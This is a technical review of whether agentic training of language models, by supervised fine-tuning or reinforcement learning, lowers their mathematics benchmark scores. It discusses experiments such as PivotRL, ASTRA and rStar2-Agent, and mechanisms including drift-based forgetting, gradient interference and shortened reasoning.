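A trade-off between agentic work and mathematics should reappear with other models and benchmarks, but it does not in the much larger table that Zeng and Papailiopoulos analyzed. As in Burnham's analysis, two components describe the data well, and the first measures general capability. The second also has older Claude models near one end, but it groups the benchmarks differently. Coding and long-context tests are at the Claude end, while competition mathematics is at the other end with agentic tests such as web search and CyberGym. The coding tests at the Claude end include BigCodeBench and MBPP+, which ask for short programs and involve no long-horizon work.

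The contrast may have more to do with age. AIME 2026 is one of the benchmarks at the mathematics end, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from 2024, is one of the models at the other end. Only 23.3% of the table contains actual scores, so the method probably had to estimate many older models' scores on the newest tests. *BenchScope* (2026) reports a clear case of age producing a component within SWE-bench Verified, where the second component mostly separates pre-2025 agents from later ones. Comparing one agent from each group on this component identifies the newer one 97% of the time.

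Differences between harnesses can also produce a component. *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026) analyses 54 agentic benchmarks. With eight models in the same harness, one component accounted for 73.7% of the variance. Adding results from other harnesses produced a second component, which accounted for 10.1% of the variance and reflected the harness. Public score tables often combine results from several harnesses, so part of an apparent difference between two developers' models could come from the harness.

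Some studies find no second component. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) applied factor analysis, a related method, to 156 models on ten benchmarks. A single factor explained 75% of the variance, and parallel analysis didn't support adding another. Burnell and colleagues had earlier found three factors in 29 models. The *ADELE technical blog* cites such conflicting results, including Burnham's, as a sign that these studies don't meet the conditions for discovering the structure of a model's abilities. This criticism seems fair, at least for the smaller components, which change with the choice of models and tests.

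Agentic skill, too, consists of partly separate abilities. *Messier* (2026) compares 55 models on five groups of agent benchmarks, including programming, office workflows and the use of graphical interfaces. It finds substantial variation common to all the groups, but also meaningful differences between them. A model could therefore get better at programming without getting better at operating a desktop.

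*From Atomic to Agentic* (2026) gives the most direct suggestion of a trade-off, but it is that specialized mathematics training may somewhat reduce agentic ability, not that agentic training reduces mathematical ability. The paper tests agentic abilities within mathematics and compares them with scores for solving whole problems. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro solve problems about equally well but differ considerably in agentic ability, and GLM-4.7 is strong at solving problems and weak as an agent. The suggested trade-off is possible, but these are different developers' finished models, and GLM-4.7 may just have had less of the relevant agentic training.

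All these methods are also too imprecise to detect small regressions. Zeng and Papailiopoulos predict missing scores with a median error of 4.6 points, which is larger than the drops of three or four points on mathematics tests between some successive model versions.

### One deep ability or many separate ones?

Burnham offers two explanations for why one component dominates. In a "deep" world, a single underlying ability determines how well a model does on tasks that seem unrelated, so improving that ability improves performance on all of them. In a "contingent" world, models have many independent abilities, which improve together only because customers want all of them and developers pay for each one separately.

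Benchmark correlations would be roughly the same in both cases. Krakauer makes a similar point using research on human intelligence, where scores on different mental tests also correlate. Psychologists can summarize these correlations as one general factor without having shown that a single mental capacity causes them. Overlapping skills could also produce such correlations, as could overlapping training data in language models.

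Burnham takes Claudiness as slight evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic concentrated on agentic coding and its models did not become exceptional at advanced mathematics without further investment. He thinks developers' heavy spending on specialized training data may be stronger evidence, although they might buy such data even if skills transferred well between tasks. He suggests testing whether scores on an unusual benchmark that models could not have trained for still correlate with general capability. This is difficult because outsiders do not know what was in the training data.

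Another approach is to give every model the same preparation. Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-Before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, fine-tuned each model on material for a benchmark before testing it on that benchmark. The models' rankings then agreed much more across benchmarks, and Zhang and colleagues report that one number per model described nearly all the remaining variation. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) achieves a similar effect with reinforcement learning and a single example from the benchmark, which made the rankings on two sets of mathematics problems more similar.

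These experiments support a mixture of the two worlds. A model's potential seems mostly deep, but its scores on release also depend on what its developer trained it on. If this carries over to agentic tasks, a strong agent with disappointing mathematics scores may just have had too little training in mathematics, and some more could close most of the gap. That is uncertain, because long-horizon tasks require a model to operate software as well as answer questions.

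We should not expect agentic training to make a model worse at mathematics in either world. In the deep world, training that raises the underlying ability should raise mathematics scores too. In the contingent world, mathematics scores should stay where they were until the developer invests in mathematics, so a new version could fall behind its rivals without scoring lower than its predecessor. A drop in ability would need another cause, such as forgetting.

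## Does agentic training itself lower mathematics scores in controlled experiments?

Agentic training lowers mathematics scores in some controlled experiments, but the large losses come from supervised fine-tuning on other models' outputs. Reinforcement learning on agentic tasks has left scores roughly unchanged, or raised them when the tasks were mathematical. Unlike the benchmark tables published with model releases, these experiments compare the same model before and after agentic training alone.

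### The same demonstrations, two training methods

*PivotRL* (2026), by researchers at NVIDIA and UC Berkeley, provides the most informative comparison. The researchers started from Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking-2507, an open 30-billion-parameter model that reasons at length before it answers. They trained separate copies on four kinds of agentic task: customer-service conversations with tool calls, software repair, terminal commands and web browsing. For each kind, they used supervised fine-tuning to train one copy to reproduce demonstrations, which are records of other models doing the tasks. They trained another copy on the same demonstrations with PivotRL, their form of reinforcement learning.

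PivotRL splits each demonstration into steps. At each step, the starting model proposes several actions, and a checker marks the acceptable ones. PivotRL keeps only the difficult steps where some proposals pass and others fail, because steps where every proposal earns the same reward give no training signal. In preliminary tests, 71% of randomly chosen steps gave no signal for this reason. During training, the model proposes a group of actions at each remaining step and earns a reward for any acceptable action, even one that differs from the demonstration. A penalty discourages the model from drifting far from its original behaviour.

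The starting model scored 86.0% on AIME 2025. Supervised fine-tuning on terminal commands cut this to 21.6%. The score was 76.3% after fine-tuning on customer service, 82.3% after software repair and 85.2% after web browsing. With reinforcement learning on the same four tasks, the scores were 82.9%, 85.6%, 85.0% and 85.8%, respectively.

In the terminal experiment, reinforcement learning preserved mathematics even though it taught the model more than fine-tuning did. It raised the Terminal-Bench score from 5.4% to 20.0%, while fine-tuning on the same demonstrations raised it only to 13.8% and erased most of the AIME score. In software repair, fine-tuning taught more, reaching 37.4% on SWE-bench Verified compared with 32.7% for reinforcement learning. Fine-tuning on web browsing lowered the AIME score by only 0.8 points, but this is less reassuring than it looks because the BrowseComp score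 also fell, from 2.5% to 1.5%.

The collapse after terminal training accounts for most of the average AIME loss from fine-tuning, which is 19.7 points with that run and 4.8 without it. The terminal demonstrations came from versions of Qwen3-Coder and Kimi K2 that do not write out long reasoning before they act, so copying them may have taught the model to stop thinking at length. The other scores fit this guess, with drops of 34.5 points on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems that are mostly easier than AIME's, and 9.3 on MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice test. But *PivotRL* does not report how long the model's AIME answers were, so the cause remains uncertain.

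All four AIME scores after reinforcement learning are below the starting model's score, by 1.2 points on average. But the four losses share a single measurement of the starting model, and if that measurement was slightly high by chance, all four trained models would appear to have got worse. The published scores are all multiples of 1/960, so each of the 30 questions was probably attempted 32 times. If so, the difference between two scores has a standard error of up to about 1.6 points. Three of the losses are well within this range, and only the 3.1-point loss after terminal training is large enough to suggest a real effect. MATH-500 scores rose slightly in three of the runs and fell by 0.05 points in the terminal run.

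PivotRL is also a shortened form of agentic training, since the model practises single steps and never has to finish a long task. With about a quarter as many turns, it reached the same SWE-bench Verified score as ordinary end-to-end reinforcement learning, in which the model works through whole tasks. The researchers did not publish a mathematics score for the end-to-end model.

### Reinforcement learning on whole tasks

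*ASTRA* (2026), by a team at Beike, a Chinese property platform, helps fill this gap. The team trained Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-32B in two stages. The first was supervised fine-tuning on generated records of multi-step tool use. The second was reinforcement learning on whole tasks of up to 32 turns, in small simulated environments where a program could check the answer to each sub-task.

The reward balanced completion against economy. If a task has n sub-tasks and the model solves k of them with c tool calls, the reward combines the share solved, r = k/n, with the yield per call, p = k/c, as

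reward = 2pr / (p + r)

A model that solves three of four sub-tasks with six calls has a share solved of r = 0.75 and a yield per call of p = 0.5, and it receives a reward of 0.6. Training collapsed when the team rewarded either quantity alone. The model made more and more tool calls when only r was rewarded, and used tools too little when only p was.

With the combined reward, both models became much better agents. On the multi-turn part of BFCL, a test of function calling, the 14-billion-parameter model rose from 44.5% to 58.1% and the 32-billion-parameter model from 47.9% to 64.3%. The team then tested mathematics with 32 attempts at each AIME question under each of two sampling settings. Averaged over the settings, the smaller model's scores changed by less than 0.3 points on both AIME 2024 and AIME 2025. The larger model lost 1.4 points on AIME 2024 and gained just over two on AIME 2025.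 These changes show no consistent decline and are small enough to be noise, so they support the team's description of the loss as negligible.

Unlike PivotRL, *ASTRA* does not penalize the model for drifting away from the original, yet the model still maintained its mathematics performance. Such a penalty may help, but it evidently isn't always necessary.

The published AIME scores don't separate the two stages, so fine-tuning may have lowered them and reinforcement learning restored them. The length of the models' answers on BFCL is weak evidence for this. The smaller model wrote an average of 380 tokens per step at the start, 172 after fine-tuning and 238 after reinforcement learning. The larger one wrote 362, 192 and 318. If fine-tuning also shortened their reasoning on AIME problems, their scores could have dipped between the two measurements.

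### Other skills that do not need tools

Imitation and reinforcement learning show a similar difference on other tests without tools. *Agentic Critical Training* (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks, without any mathematics or science data. Imitating demonstrations lowered the model's score on GPQA Diamond by 6.9 points. With SAND, a supervised method that also taught it to reflect on its actions, the model scored 81.0% on MATH-500. The paper's own method, which uses reinforcement learning to train critical reasoning about actions, scored 87.7% on MATH-500 and 53.4% on GPQA Diamond, the highest of the models tested on both. The paper is promoting this method, but the result agrees with *PivotRL* on a smaller model and a very different task.

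*daVinci-Env* (2026) reports that Qwen2.5 models with 32 and 72 billion parameters scored higher on all three of its mathematics tests after training on software engineering. MMLU-Pro scores rose from 61.6% to 67.4% for the smaller model and from 63.8% to 72.7% for the larger one. The paper attributes the mathematics gains to debugging, which it says teaches planning and logical decomposition.

Another possible explanation is that Qwen2.5 predates the routine training of models to reason at length, so almost any training that encourages step-by-step work might improve its answers. The 32-billion-parameter model gained over 29 points on HumanEval, a set of short programming exercises, while its score did not change on MMLU, an easier multiple-choice test that depends more on knowledge. Current reasoning models have already had most of this improvement. *daVinci-Dev* (2026), which also starts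 from Qwen2.5 but adds agentic data earlier, during mid-training, reports much smaller gains of 0.7 and 1.6 points on GPQA's main set.

Mercor, a company that sells training environments, tested a larger and more recent model, GLM-4.7. It had already post-trained the model on law, consulting and corporate finance tasks from the development set of APEX-Agents, its benchmark of professional work, to produce AC-Small. *Generalization results from training on the APEX-Agents dev set* (Robinson, 2026) compares the two models on APEX, a related Mercor benchmark that supplies the necessary files and requires no tools. GLM-4.7 scored 52.5% and AC-Small scored 58.2%, with eight runs per task. AC-Small also outscored GLM-4.7 on two agentic tests from outside Mercor.

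Most of the APEX gain came from medicine, which the training tasks did not cover, and from law. The finance score fell slightly, within the margin of error. Robinson attributes the medical gain to better working habits. In one diagnostic write-up, both models chose the right categories of test, but GLM-4.7 left out clinically important details that AC-Small included. Such habits raise the score on a long report but would help less on an AIME question, where only the final integer is graded.

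The comparison includes no competition mathematics. Robinson describes scores as flat on Humanity's Last Exam, with one attempt per question, and on GPQA, with three. These results are evidence against a large general loss, although Mercor has a commercial interest in showing that its training data improves models broadly.

### When the agentic tasks are mathematical

Agentic training can raise AIME scores substantially if the agent's job is to solve mathematics problems with a code tool. *rStar2-Agent* (Shang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) trained a 14-billion-parameter model this way at Microsoft Research. It started from Qwen3-14B-Base, which had not been post-trained, and fine-tuned it on about 220,000 examples of function calls, instruction following and chat, deliberately chosen to avoid teaching long reasoning. After this fine-tuning, the model's MATH-500 score fell from 62.0% to 57.4%,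 which the paper calls comparable, and the model could solve almost no AIME problems.

The researchers then trained the model with reinforcement learning on 42,000 mathematics problems with integer answers. The model could write Python code, read the result and continue reasoning, and it earned a reward only for a correct final answer. After 510 training steps, its AIME 2024 score had risen from 3.3% to 80.6% and its AIME 2025 score from 0% to 69.8%, averaged over 16 attempts per question. Its GPQA Diamond score rose from 42.1% to 60.9% without any science training.

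Most of this rise reflects the model's weak performance at the start. Qwen's own post-trained version of the same base model scores 79.3% and 70.4% on the two AIME papers, about the same level that agentic training reached. The narrow training on mathematics also slightly weakened the model's general tool use, which is closer to ordinary agentic work, lowering its BFCL score from 63.1% to 60.8%.

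Luo, Feng and colleagues (2025) provide a better control in *AgentMath*. They trained one copy of Qwen3-8B-Base on 20,000 plain-text examples and another on the same examples with the heavy calculations replaced by code and its output. After supervised fine-tuning, the text model scored 49.2% on AIME 2025 and the tool model 53.3%. Reinforcement learning raised the text model's score to 57.5% in about 1,600 steps and the tool model's to 67.5% in about 400. With the full training set, the reinforcement-learning stage raised AIME 2024 scores from 78.4% to 89.8% and AIME 2025 scores from 72.2% to 84.7%, averaged over 32 attempts per question.

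Both teams let their agents run Python during the test. This changes what AIME measures, because a program can do calculations or search through cases that a model would otherwise have to work out in text. Luo and colleagues list OpenAI's o3 at 88.9% on AIME 2025 without tools and 98.4% with them. Their training also gave a bonus for each code block in a correct solution, and the share of solutions that used code rose from 70% to 95%. The results show that agentic training can improve mathematics scores when models can use Python, but they don't show how these models would score without it.

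### What decides whether scores rise or fall

The table brings the results together, with scores rounded to one decimal place. "RL" means reinforcement learning.

| Study | Starting model | Agentic training | Test | Score before → after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *PivotRL* | Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking | Customer service | AIME 2025 | Fine-tuning: 86.0 → 76.3; RL: 86.0 → 85.6 |
| *PivotRL* | Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking | Software repair | AIME 2025 | Fine-tuning: 86.0 → 82.3; RL: 86.0 → 85.0 |
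| *PivotRL* | Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking | Terminal commands | AIME 2025 | Fine-tuning: 86.0 → 21.6; RL: 86.0 → 82.9 |
| *PivotRL* | Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking | Web browsing | AIME 2025 | Fine-tuning: 86.0 → 85.2; RL: 86.0 → 85.8 |
| *ASTRA* | Qwen3-14B | Tool use; fine-tuning, then RL | AIME 2024; AIME 2025 | 79.3 → 79.5; 66.8 → 66.6 |
| *ASTRA* | Qwen3-32B | Tool use; fine-tuning, then RL | AIME 2024; AIME 2025 | 82.7 → 81.3; 66.4 → 68.7 |
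| *Agentic Critical Training* | Qwen3-8B | Household tasks in text; imitation | GPQA Diamond | Down 6.9 points |
| *daVinci-Env* | Qwen2.5-32B; Qwen2.5-72B | Software engineering | MMLU-Pro | 61.6 → 67.4; 63.8 → 72.7 |
| *daVinci-Dev* | Qwen2.5 models | Software engineering, in mid-training | GPQA main set | 38.2 → 38.8; 43.3 → 44.9 |
| Robinson | GLM-4.7 | Professional tasks | APEX, without tools | 52.5 → 58.2 |
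| Shang and colleagues | Qwen3-14B-Base | Function calls, instructions and chat; fine-tuning | MATH-500 | 62.0 → 57.4 |
| Shang and colleagues | The same model after fine-tuning | Mathematics with Python; RL | AIME 2024; AIME 2025, with Python | 3.3 → 80.6; 0 → 69.8 |
| Luo and colleagues | Qwen3-8B-Base after fine-tuning | Mathematics with Python; RL | AIME 2024; AIME 2025, with Python | 78.4 → 89.8; 72.2 → 84.7 |

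The evidence is strongest for training method as a factor in lower mathematics scores, because *PivotRL* compares fine-tuning with reinforcement learning using the same starting model and demonstrations. AIME scores fell more with fine-tuning in all four training domains. A likely reason is that reinforcement learning adjusts answers the model already tends to give, whereas fine-tuning trains it towards another model's answers.

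The content of the training also matters. Fine-tuning lowered AIME scores by 0.8 to 64.5 points depending on the demonstrations, and the largest gains came from training on mathematics. None of these experiments varies the share of mathematics in an otherwise agentic mixture, so they can't show how much mathematics would prevent a loss.

The starting model also affects the result. Any training that makes a base model or an older model reason can raise its score a lot, while the score of a reasoning model that already gets 86% on AIME has much further to fall. The rise in *rStar2-Agent* is therefore not directly comparable with the losses in *PivotRL*.

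There is less evidence about model size. The two models in *ASTRA* showed no systematic difference, but both are medium-sized. *Arctic-SWE* (2026) suggests that very small models forget more easily. Its developers removed some tasks from the training set during long runs of reinforcement learning on software tasks. A 4-billion-parameter model later got worse at the removed tasks, although the decline did not show up in its training reward. A 9-billion-parameter model scored 0.97 on its own removed tasks at both step 350 and step 500. The forgotten skill was software repair, not mathematics.

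Longer training may also increase forgetting. In *Agentic-OPD* (2026), researchers trained a 3-billion-parameter model to answer questions by searching, and tested it every five steps for 500 steps. Even the best saved version failed tasks that other versions had solved, and this gap widened as training continued. Some of the gap would appear even without forgetting, because a hundred imperfect versions will together solve more tasks than any one of them. The paper also cites earlier work by Li and colleagues that found similar losses during mathematics training, so the problem isn't limited to agentic training. We still lack an experiment that tracks AIME scores through a long agentic run.

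### The experiments are far smaller than a frontier developer's training

The main limitation of these experiments is their small scale. Shang and colleagues finished their reinforcement learning in a week on 64 processors. The software run in *PivotRL* took 130 steps and about 133,000 single-turn attempts to reach its reported score. Apart from Mercor's GLM-4.7, the models in the table have at most 72 billion parameters, about a tenth as many as GLM-5. Larger models don't always get larger training runs. *Post-Training on Office Work Improves Software Engineering* (2026) describes training a 122-billion-parameter model on just 363 long tasks, and concludes that controlled comparisons are needed before anyone draws causal lessons from the result.

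Frontier developers train for longer and on many more tasks than the published experiments do, often on several kinds of task in succession. A one-point loss, too small to detect in a single short run, could grow over a sequence of such runs, or it could stop growing once the model had adapted to using tools. The experiments don't show which is more likely. Most also appear to report only one training run per condition, so they can't show how much results vary between runs. *Self-Evolve With a Reference* (2026), a paper on training agents that use tools, uses a better standard, averaging five independent training runs for each method.

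NVIDIA used PivotRL at production scale to train its 120-billion-parameter Nemotron-3-Super, whose SWE-bench Verified score rose from 12.9% to 61.3% during the reinforcement-learning stage. *PivotRL* gives only agentic scores for this model. NVIDIA also trained it on reasoning and chat during that stage, so any change in its mathematics score would have reflected the combined effect of all that training.

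## How can training for one skill weaken another?

Training for one skill can weaken another in at least four ways. The model's overall behaviour can drift from what it was before, or updates for two skills can pull the same parameters in different directions. Training can also shorten the model's reasoning, or cause the model to stop showing an ability it still has. Researchers have found evidence for all four in small models. In large agentic models, the best evidence is for shorter reasoning, but it comes from comparing two models that also differ in other ways.

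### Forgetting through drift

A language model gives every possible answer to a prompt some probability, and training changes these probabilities. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far they have moved. If π₀ is the original model and π the trained one, the divergence on a prompt x is

KL(π₀ ‖ π) = Σ π₀(y | x) · log( π₀(y | x) / π(y | x) )

where the sum runs over all answers y. The result is zero if the two models behave identically. It becomes large if the trained model has almost stopped giving answers that the original often gave.

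In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) found that this drift predicts forgetting even when measured only on prompts from the new task. Training language models many times takes a lot of compute, so they tested this mostly on a very small network that had learned to sort images of digits into odd and even and to recognize items of clothing. They trained it further on the digits alone and measured how much it forgot about clothing. The network answered with a digit, and any even digit counted as correct for an even image, so it could solve the task in many ways.

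Some of these ways change the original behaviour much more than others. Suppose the network, shown a 4, starts by giving each even digit a probability of 0.16 and each odd digit 0.04, so it is right 80% of the time. Reinforcement learning that rewards any even digit might raise each of them to 0.198. Supervised fine-tuning in which every even image is labelled "0" might raise "0" alone to 0.99. Both networks are now right 99% of the time, but the divergence from the original is about 0.43 for the first and 3.6 for the second.

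Across hundreds of such runs, a simple curve based on drift explained 96% of the variation in forgetting, and the same curve fit both training methods. The size of the parameter change explained at most 58%. Shenfeld and colleagues also worked out which correct labels would cause the least drift. Fine-tuning on those labels caused less forgetting than reinforcement learning did, which is good evidence that drift matters more than the method.

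The researchers had designed this network to reproduce a difference they had already seen in a language model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, after training it on mathematics, chemistry questions or tool use. For each task they tried dozens of training settings and plotted the best performance on old tests against accuracy on the new task. As accuracy on the new task rose, performance on the old tests stayed almost level with reinforcement learning but fell with fine-tuning, most steeply for mathematics. After fine-tuning on tool use, the model kept some of its old skill at moderate accuracy on the new task, but lost it quickly as that accuracy rose. Drift explained 71% of the variation in forgetting in the language model. The old tests covered general knowledge, common sense, following instructions and short programs, but not competition mathematics.

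This difference arises because reinforcement learning is on-policy, meaning that the model learns from answers it has just written. Training makes successful answers more likely but roughly preserves their probabilities relative to one another. In the digit example, discarding the odd answers and rescaling the rest would give every even digit a probability of 0.2. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, with a reward of 0 or 1 and some simplifying assumptions, this process ends at the perfect solution closest to the starting model. (The proof measures closeness by the divergence with the two models swapped, which predicted forgetting almost as well.) Fine-tuning instead pulls the model towards the demonstrator's answers, however unusual they are for the model.

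Reinforcement learning also differs from fine-tuning in penalizing wrong answers, so the researchers tested the effects of the penalty and on-policy training separately on the chemistry task. Both on-policy methods caused little forgetting, with or without the penalty, while the two that used fixed outside data caused more. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) reaches the same conclusion. It also reports that fine-tuning on answers collected once from the initial model did not protect old skills enough, but collecting new answers on each pass through the data substantially reduced forgetting.

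Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2025) tested how new training affects a model's existing skills, including mathematics, in *Why Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Preserves Prior Knowledge Better*. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on a new set of mathematics problems and then retested it on GSM8K, a set of school word problems, and MATH-500.

| Training on the new problems | New problems (%) | GSM8K (%) | MATH-500 (%) |
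|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.1 | 90.1 | 66.6 |
| Reinforcement learning | 49.3 | 90.2 | 64.8 |
| Fine-tuning on correct answers written by the reinforcement-learning model | 53.4 | 90.3 | 66.4 |
| Fine-tuning on reasoning written by GPT-4o | 45.0 | 85.8 | 57.2 |
| Fine-tuning on final answers only | 30.3 | 21.8 | 26.4 |

The last three rows use the same training method, so the differences between them come from the data. Training on reasoning from GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, lowered the MATH-500 score by over nine points. Training on reasoning in the trained model's own style barely lowered the score and taught the model more. This fits the AIME results in *PivotRL*, where copying other models' terminal sessions lowered scores far more than reinforcement learning on the same sessions did.

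However, a model can drift little on the new task and still get worse at an old one. *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* (2026) proves that the possible loss on an old task depends on how far the model drifts on that task's own prompts. Staying close to the original model on new prompts protects the old task only if the two kinds of prompt are similar enough. AIME questions look nothing like terminal sessions, so a model could behave much as it did before in the terminal but solve AIME problems differently. A developer can check for this in mathematics by running the old and new versions on the same problems, but cannot check every skill a model has.

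### Interference between reasoning and tool use

A model can forget a skill that training leaves out. Skills can also interfere with each other even when training includes both, because they share parameters. In *Reasoning and Tool-use Compete in Agentic RL*, Li, Yi and colleagues (2026) looked for this interference in agents that answer factual questions with a search engine. They counted the agents' written thoughts as reasoning and their search queries as tool use.

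At each training step, an algorithm calculates a gradient, the direction in which to change the parameters to increase the reward fastest. Every token the agent wrote contributes to it. By masking the contributions of one kind of token, Li and colleagues could train a model on one skill while keeping the tasks and settings the same. They compared six variants:

- the original model;
- a model trained only on its reasoning tokens;
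- a model trained only on its tool-use tokens;
- a model trained on both, as usual;
- a hybrid in which the original model writes the reasoning and the tool-trained model writes the queries;
- a hybrid in which the reasoning-trained model writes the reasoning and the original model writes the queries.

The hybrids switch between models during the test, so they combine separately trained parameters without any joint training.

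Each variant answered each question 50 times. The researchers converted its success rate s into log-odds, z = log(s / (1 − s)), and treated z as a sum of effects, one for each skill and one for each pair of skills trained together. Six variants give six equations for the six unknown effects, so every question has its own solution. The effect of training reasoning and tool use together comes out as

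interaction = z(both) − z(reasoning only) − z(tool use only) + z(original)

A positive value means joint training did better than the two separate gains added together, and a negative value means it did worse. The values were mostly negative on every dataset for all three models tested, which had 3 to 8 billion parameters. Each skill on its own mostly had a positive interaction with the original model.

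The interaction can be negative even when joint training improves the model. Suppose the original model answers a question correctly 20% of the time and each specialist 50% of the time. Adding the two gains in log-odds predicts 80% for the jointly trained model. If it gets 70%, the interaction is about −0.54, even though the model beats both specialists. The negative values were concentrated on questions that each specialist already answered well. There was little left to gain on those questions, so a ceiling effect may account for part of the result.

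To explain the interference, Li and colleagues measured the angle between the reasoning and tool-use gradients in the same attempt and found that it was close to 90 degrees. Two random directions in a space with billions of dimensions are nearly always close to perpendicular, so this result alone would mean little. But gradients for the same skill from different attempts pointed in similar directions, so the two skills seem to need different changes to the parameters.

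When two skills have perpendicular gradients, a small step that combines them slows progress on each skill but weakens neither. Suppose each gradient has length 1 and the update is a weighted sum of the two. Progress on a skill is then the dot product of the update with that skill's gradient. A skill trained alone makes progress of 1. If the gradients are perpendicular and each has a weight of 0.5, each skill makes progress of 0.5.

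Now suppose the angle between the gradients is 120 degrees, so that their dot product is −0.5, and that agentic work has a weight of 0.8 and mathematics 0.2. Progress on agentic work is 0.8 − 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.7. Progress on mathematics is 0.2 − 0.8 × 0.5 = −0.2, so mathematics gets worse even though it makes up a fifth of the training. With these weights, mathematics gets worse only at angles above about 104 degrees. If training includes no mathematics, it gets worse at any angle above 90 degrees.

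Perpendicular gradients can explain why an agent improves more slowly, but a loss of skill requires gradients that point in partly opposite directions. Measurements so far show little strong opposition. *Local Conflict, Targeted Repair* (2026) studies reinforcement learning on several subjects at once. It finds that conflicts within particular parts of the network were most pronounced between mathematics and question answering, but even these gradients were close to perpendicular. *Advancing General-Purpose Reasoning Models with Modular Gradient Surgery* (2026) compares mathematics with chat and finds that the frequency and size of conflicts vary a lot across the network. An average over the whole model can hide such local opposition.

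Competition scores also suggest that the net harm is small. *To Mix or To Merge* (2026) compares a model trained by reinforcement learning on mathematics alone with one trained on several subjects, using 64 attempts at each AIME 2025 problem. The second model scored higher overall, doing better on 16 problems, worse on 11 and equally well on three. Some of these differences must be noise, since chance alone can easily shift the comparison on a single problem by nine percentage points.

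*SFT Conflicts, RL Coexists* (2026) gives a theoretical reason why reinforcement learning may cause less interference than fine-tuning. It divides each attempt's gradient into a part common to all tasks and a part specific to the attempt. In reinforcement learning, the advantages within a group of attempts sum to zero, so the common part cancels out, which would keep updates for different tasks more independent. Fine-tuning gives every example the same positive weight, so the common part remains and links the updates for different tasks. This does not fully explain why fine-tuning does harm, because the common part could also help both tasks.

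### Separating the two skills

If skills interfere because they share parameters, giving each skill its own parameters should help. Li and colleagues tested this with DART, which freezes the original model and adds two adapters (small sets of extra parameters), one for reasoning and one for tool use. A marker at the start of each tool call switches the model from the reasoning adapter to the tool-use adapter, so no trainable parameter receives gradients from both skills.

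The table compares DART with ordinary joint training on the same data. The question-answering scores are for Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and the database scores for Qwen2.5-7B-Coder.

| Benchmark | Task | Joint training (%) | DART (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | Single-fact questions | 39.7 | 45.1 |
| TriviaQA | Single-fact questions | 56.5 | 60.2 |
| PopQA | Single-fact questions | 39.1 | 47.6 |
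| HotpotQA | Questions that need several documents | 33.1 | 39.2 |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | Questions that need several documents | 31.0 | 37.6 |
| Musique | Questions that need several documents | 12.4 | 14.3 |
| Bamboogle | Questions that need several documents | 23.2 | 35.2 |
| BIRD-Dev | Database queries | 49.1 | 52.2 |
| Spider-Dev | Database queries | 80.9 | 82.5 |
| Spider-DK | Database queries | 71.2 | 71.4 |
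| Spider-Realistic | Database queries | 76.1 | 78.2 |
| Spider-Syn | Database queries | 69.3 | 71.4 |
| Spider-Test | Database queries | 82.8 | 82.9 |

DART scored higher than joint training on all 13, by an average of 6.3 points on the questions and 1.5 on the databases. Extra parameters do not explain this, because a single adapter of the same total size did only about as well as joint training. Two separate models, one for each skill, did about as well as DART. Joint training sometimes does better, as with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on Bamboogle, where it scored 40.0% to DART's 39.7%.

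Li and colleagues also gave both models the same retrieved passages, so that only their reasoning could differ, and DART still answered more questions correctly. Joint training had therefore held back reasoning as well as searching. This makes the study relevant to mathematics, but only indirectly, because it tested question answering and database tasks rather than competition problems. It also compared two ways of training rather than one model before and after training. Joint training still helped a great deal, since the untrained 3-billion-parameter model, answering without search, averaged only 13.4% on the seven question sets.

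### Shorter reasoning

A model can do worse on hard problems because training has taught it to think less. Agent developers have good reasons to discourage long reasoning. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), DeepSeek's report on its open model of that name, states that the model often checked its own work needlessly during tool use, which frequently took it past its 128,000-token limit and lowered its scores.

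Long reasoning also helps very little on some agentic tasks. DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 72.1% on SWE-bench Verified without its thinking mode and 73.1% with it. Reinforcement learning on tasks like these would do little to reinforce long reasoning. Thinking helped much more on other tasks, raising the score from 37.1% to 46.4% on Terminal-Bench 2.0 and from 26.5% to 38.0% on MCP-Mark, another test of tool use.

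Instructions in the training data can also encourage brevity. When DeepSeek first taught the model to use tools while reasoning, its prompt included "Keep your reasoning succinct; let the code do the heavy lifting." This makes sense for an agent with a Python interpreter, but it could hurt performance if the model also kept its reasoning short on AIME problems without tools. *DeepSeek-V3.2* does not test whether this happened.

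The most useful evidence comes from comparing two versions of DeepSeek-V3.2. DeepSeek trained the standard version on reasoning, agentic tasks and human preferences together, with a penalty for long answers. It trained the other version, DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, on reasoning alone, with a smaller length penalty. The table gives both versions' scores, with the average number of output tokens in brackets.

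| Benchmark | DeepSeek-V3.2 | DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 93.1% (16,000) | 96.0% (23,000) |
| HMMT February 2025 | 92.5% (19,000) | 99.2% (27,000) |
| HMMT November 2025 | 90.2% (18,000) | 94.4% (25,000) |
| IMOAnswerBench | 78.3% (27,000) | 84.5% (45,000) |
| LiveCodeBench | 83.3% (16,000) | 88.7% (27,000) |
| Codeforces (rating) | 2386 (42,000) | 2701 (77,000) |
| GPQA Diamond | 82.4% (7,000) | 85.7% (16,000) |
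| Humanity's Last Exam | 25.1% (21,000) | 30.6% (35,000) |

Speciale scored higher on every test and used 1.4 to 2.3 times as many tokens. It led by 2.9 to 6.7 points on the four mathematics tests. Scores drop by as much between some successive releases, so a developer could cause such a regression by choosing a stricter length penalty.

Even a mild length penalty could be enough to reduce accuracy. On AIME, Speciale used about 7,000 more tokens per problem and gained 2.9 points. If a correct answer earns a reward of 1, the extra tokens raise the average reward by 0.029. A penalty of more than about 0.004 per thousand tokens would outweigh this gain, so training would favour shorter answers. DeepSeek deliberately traded accuracy for shorter answers to reduce cost and delay for users.

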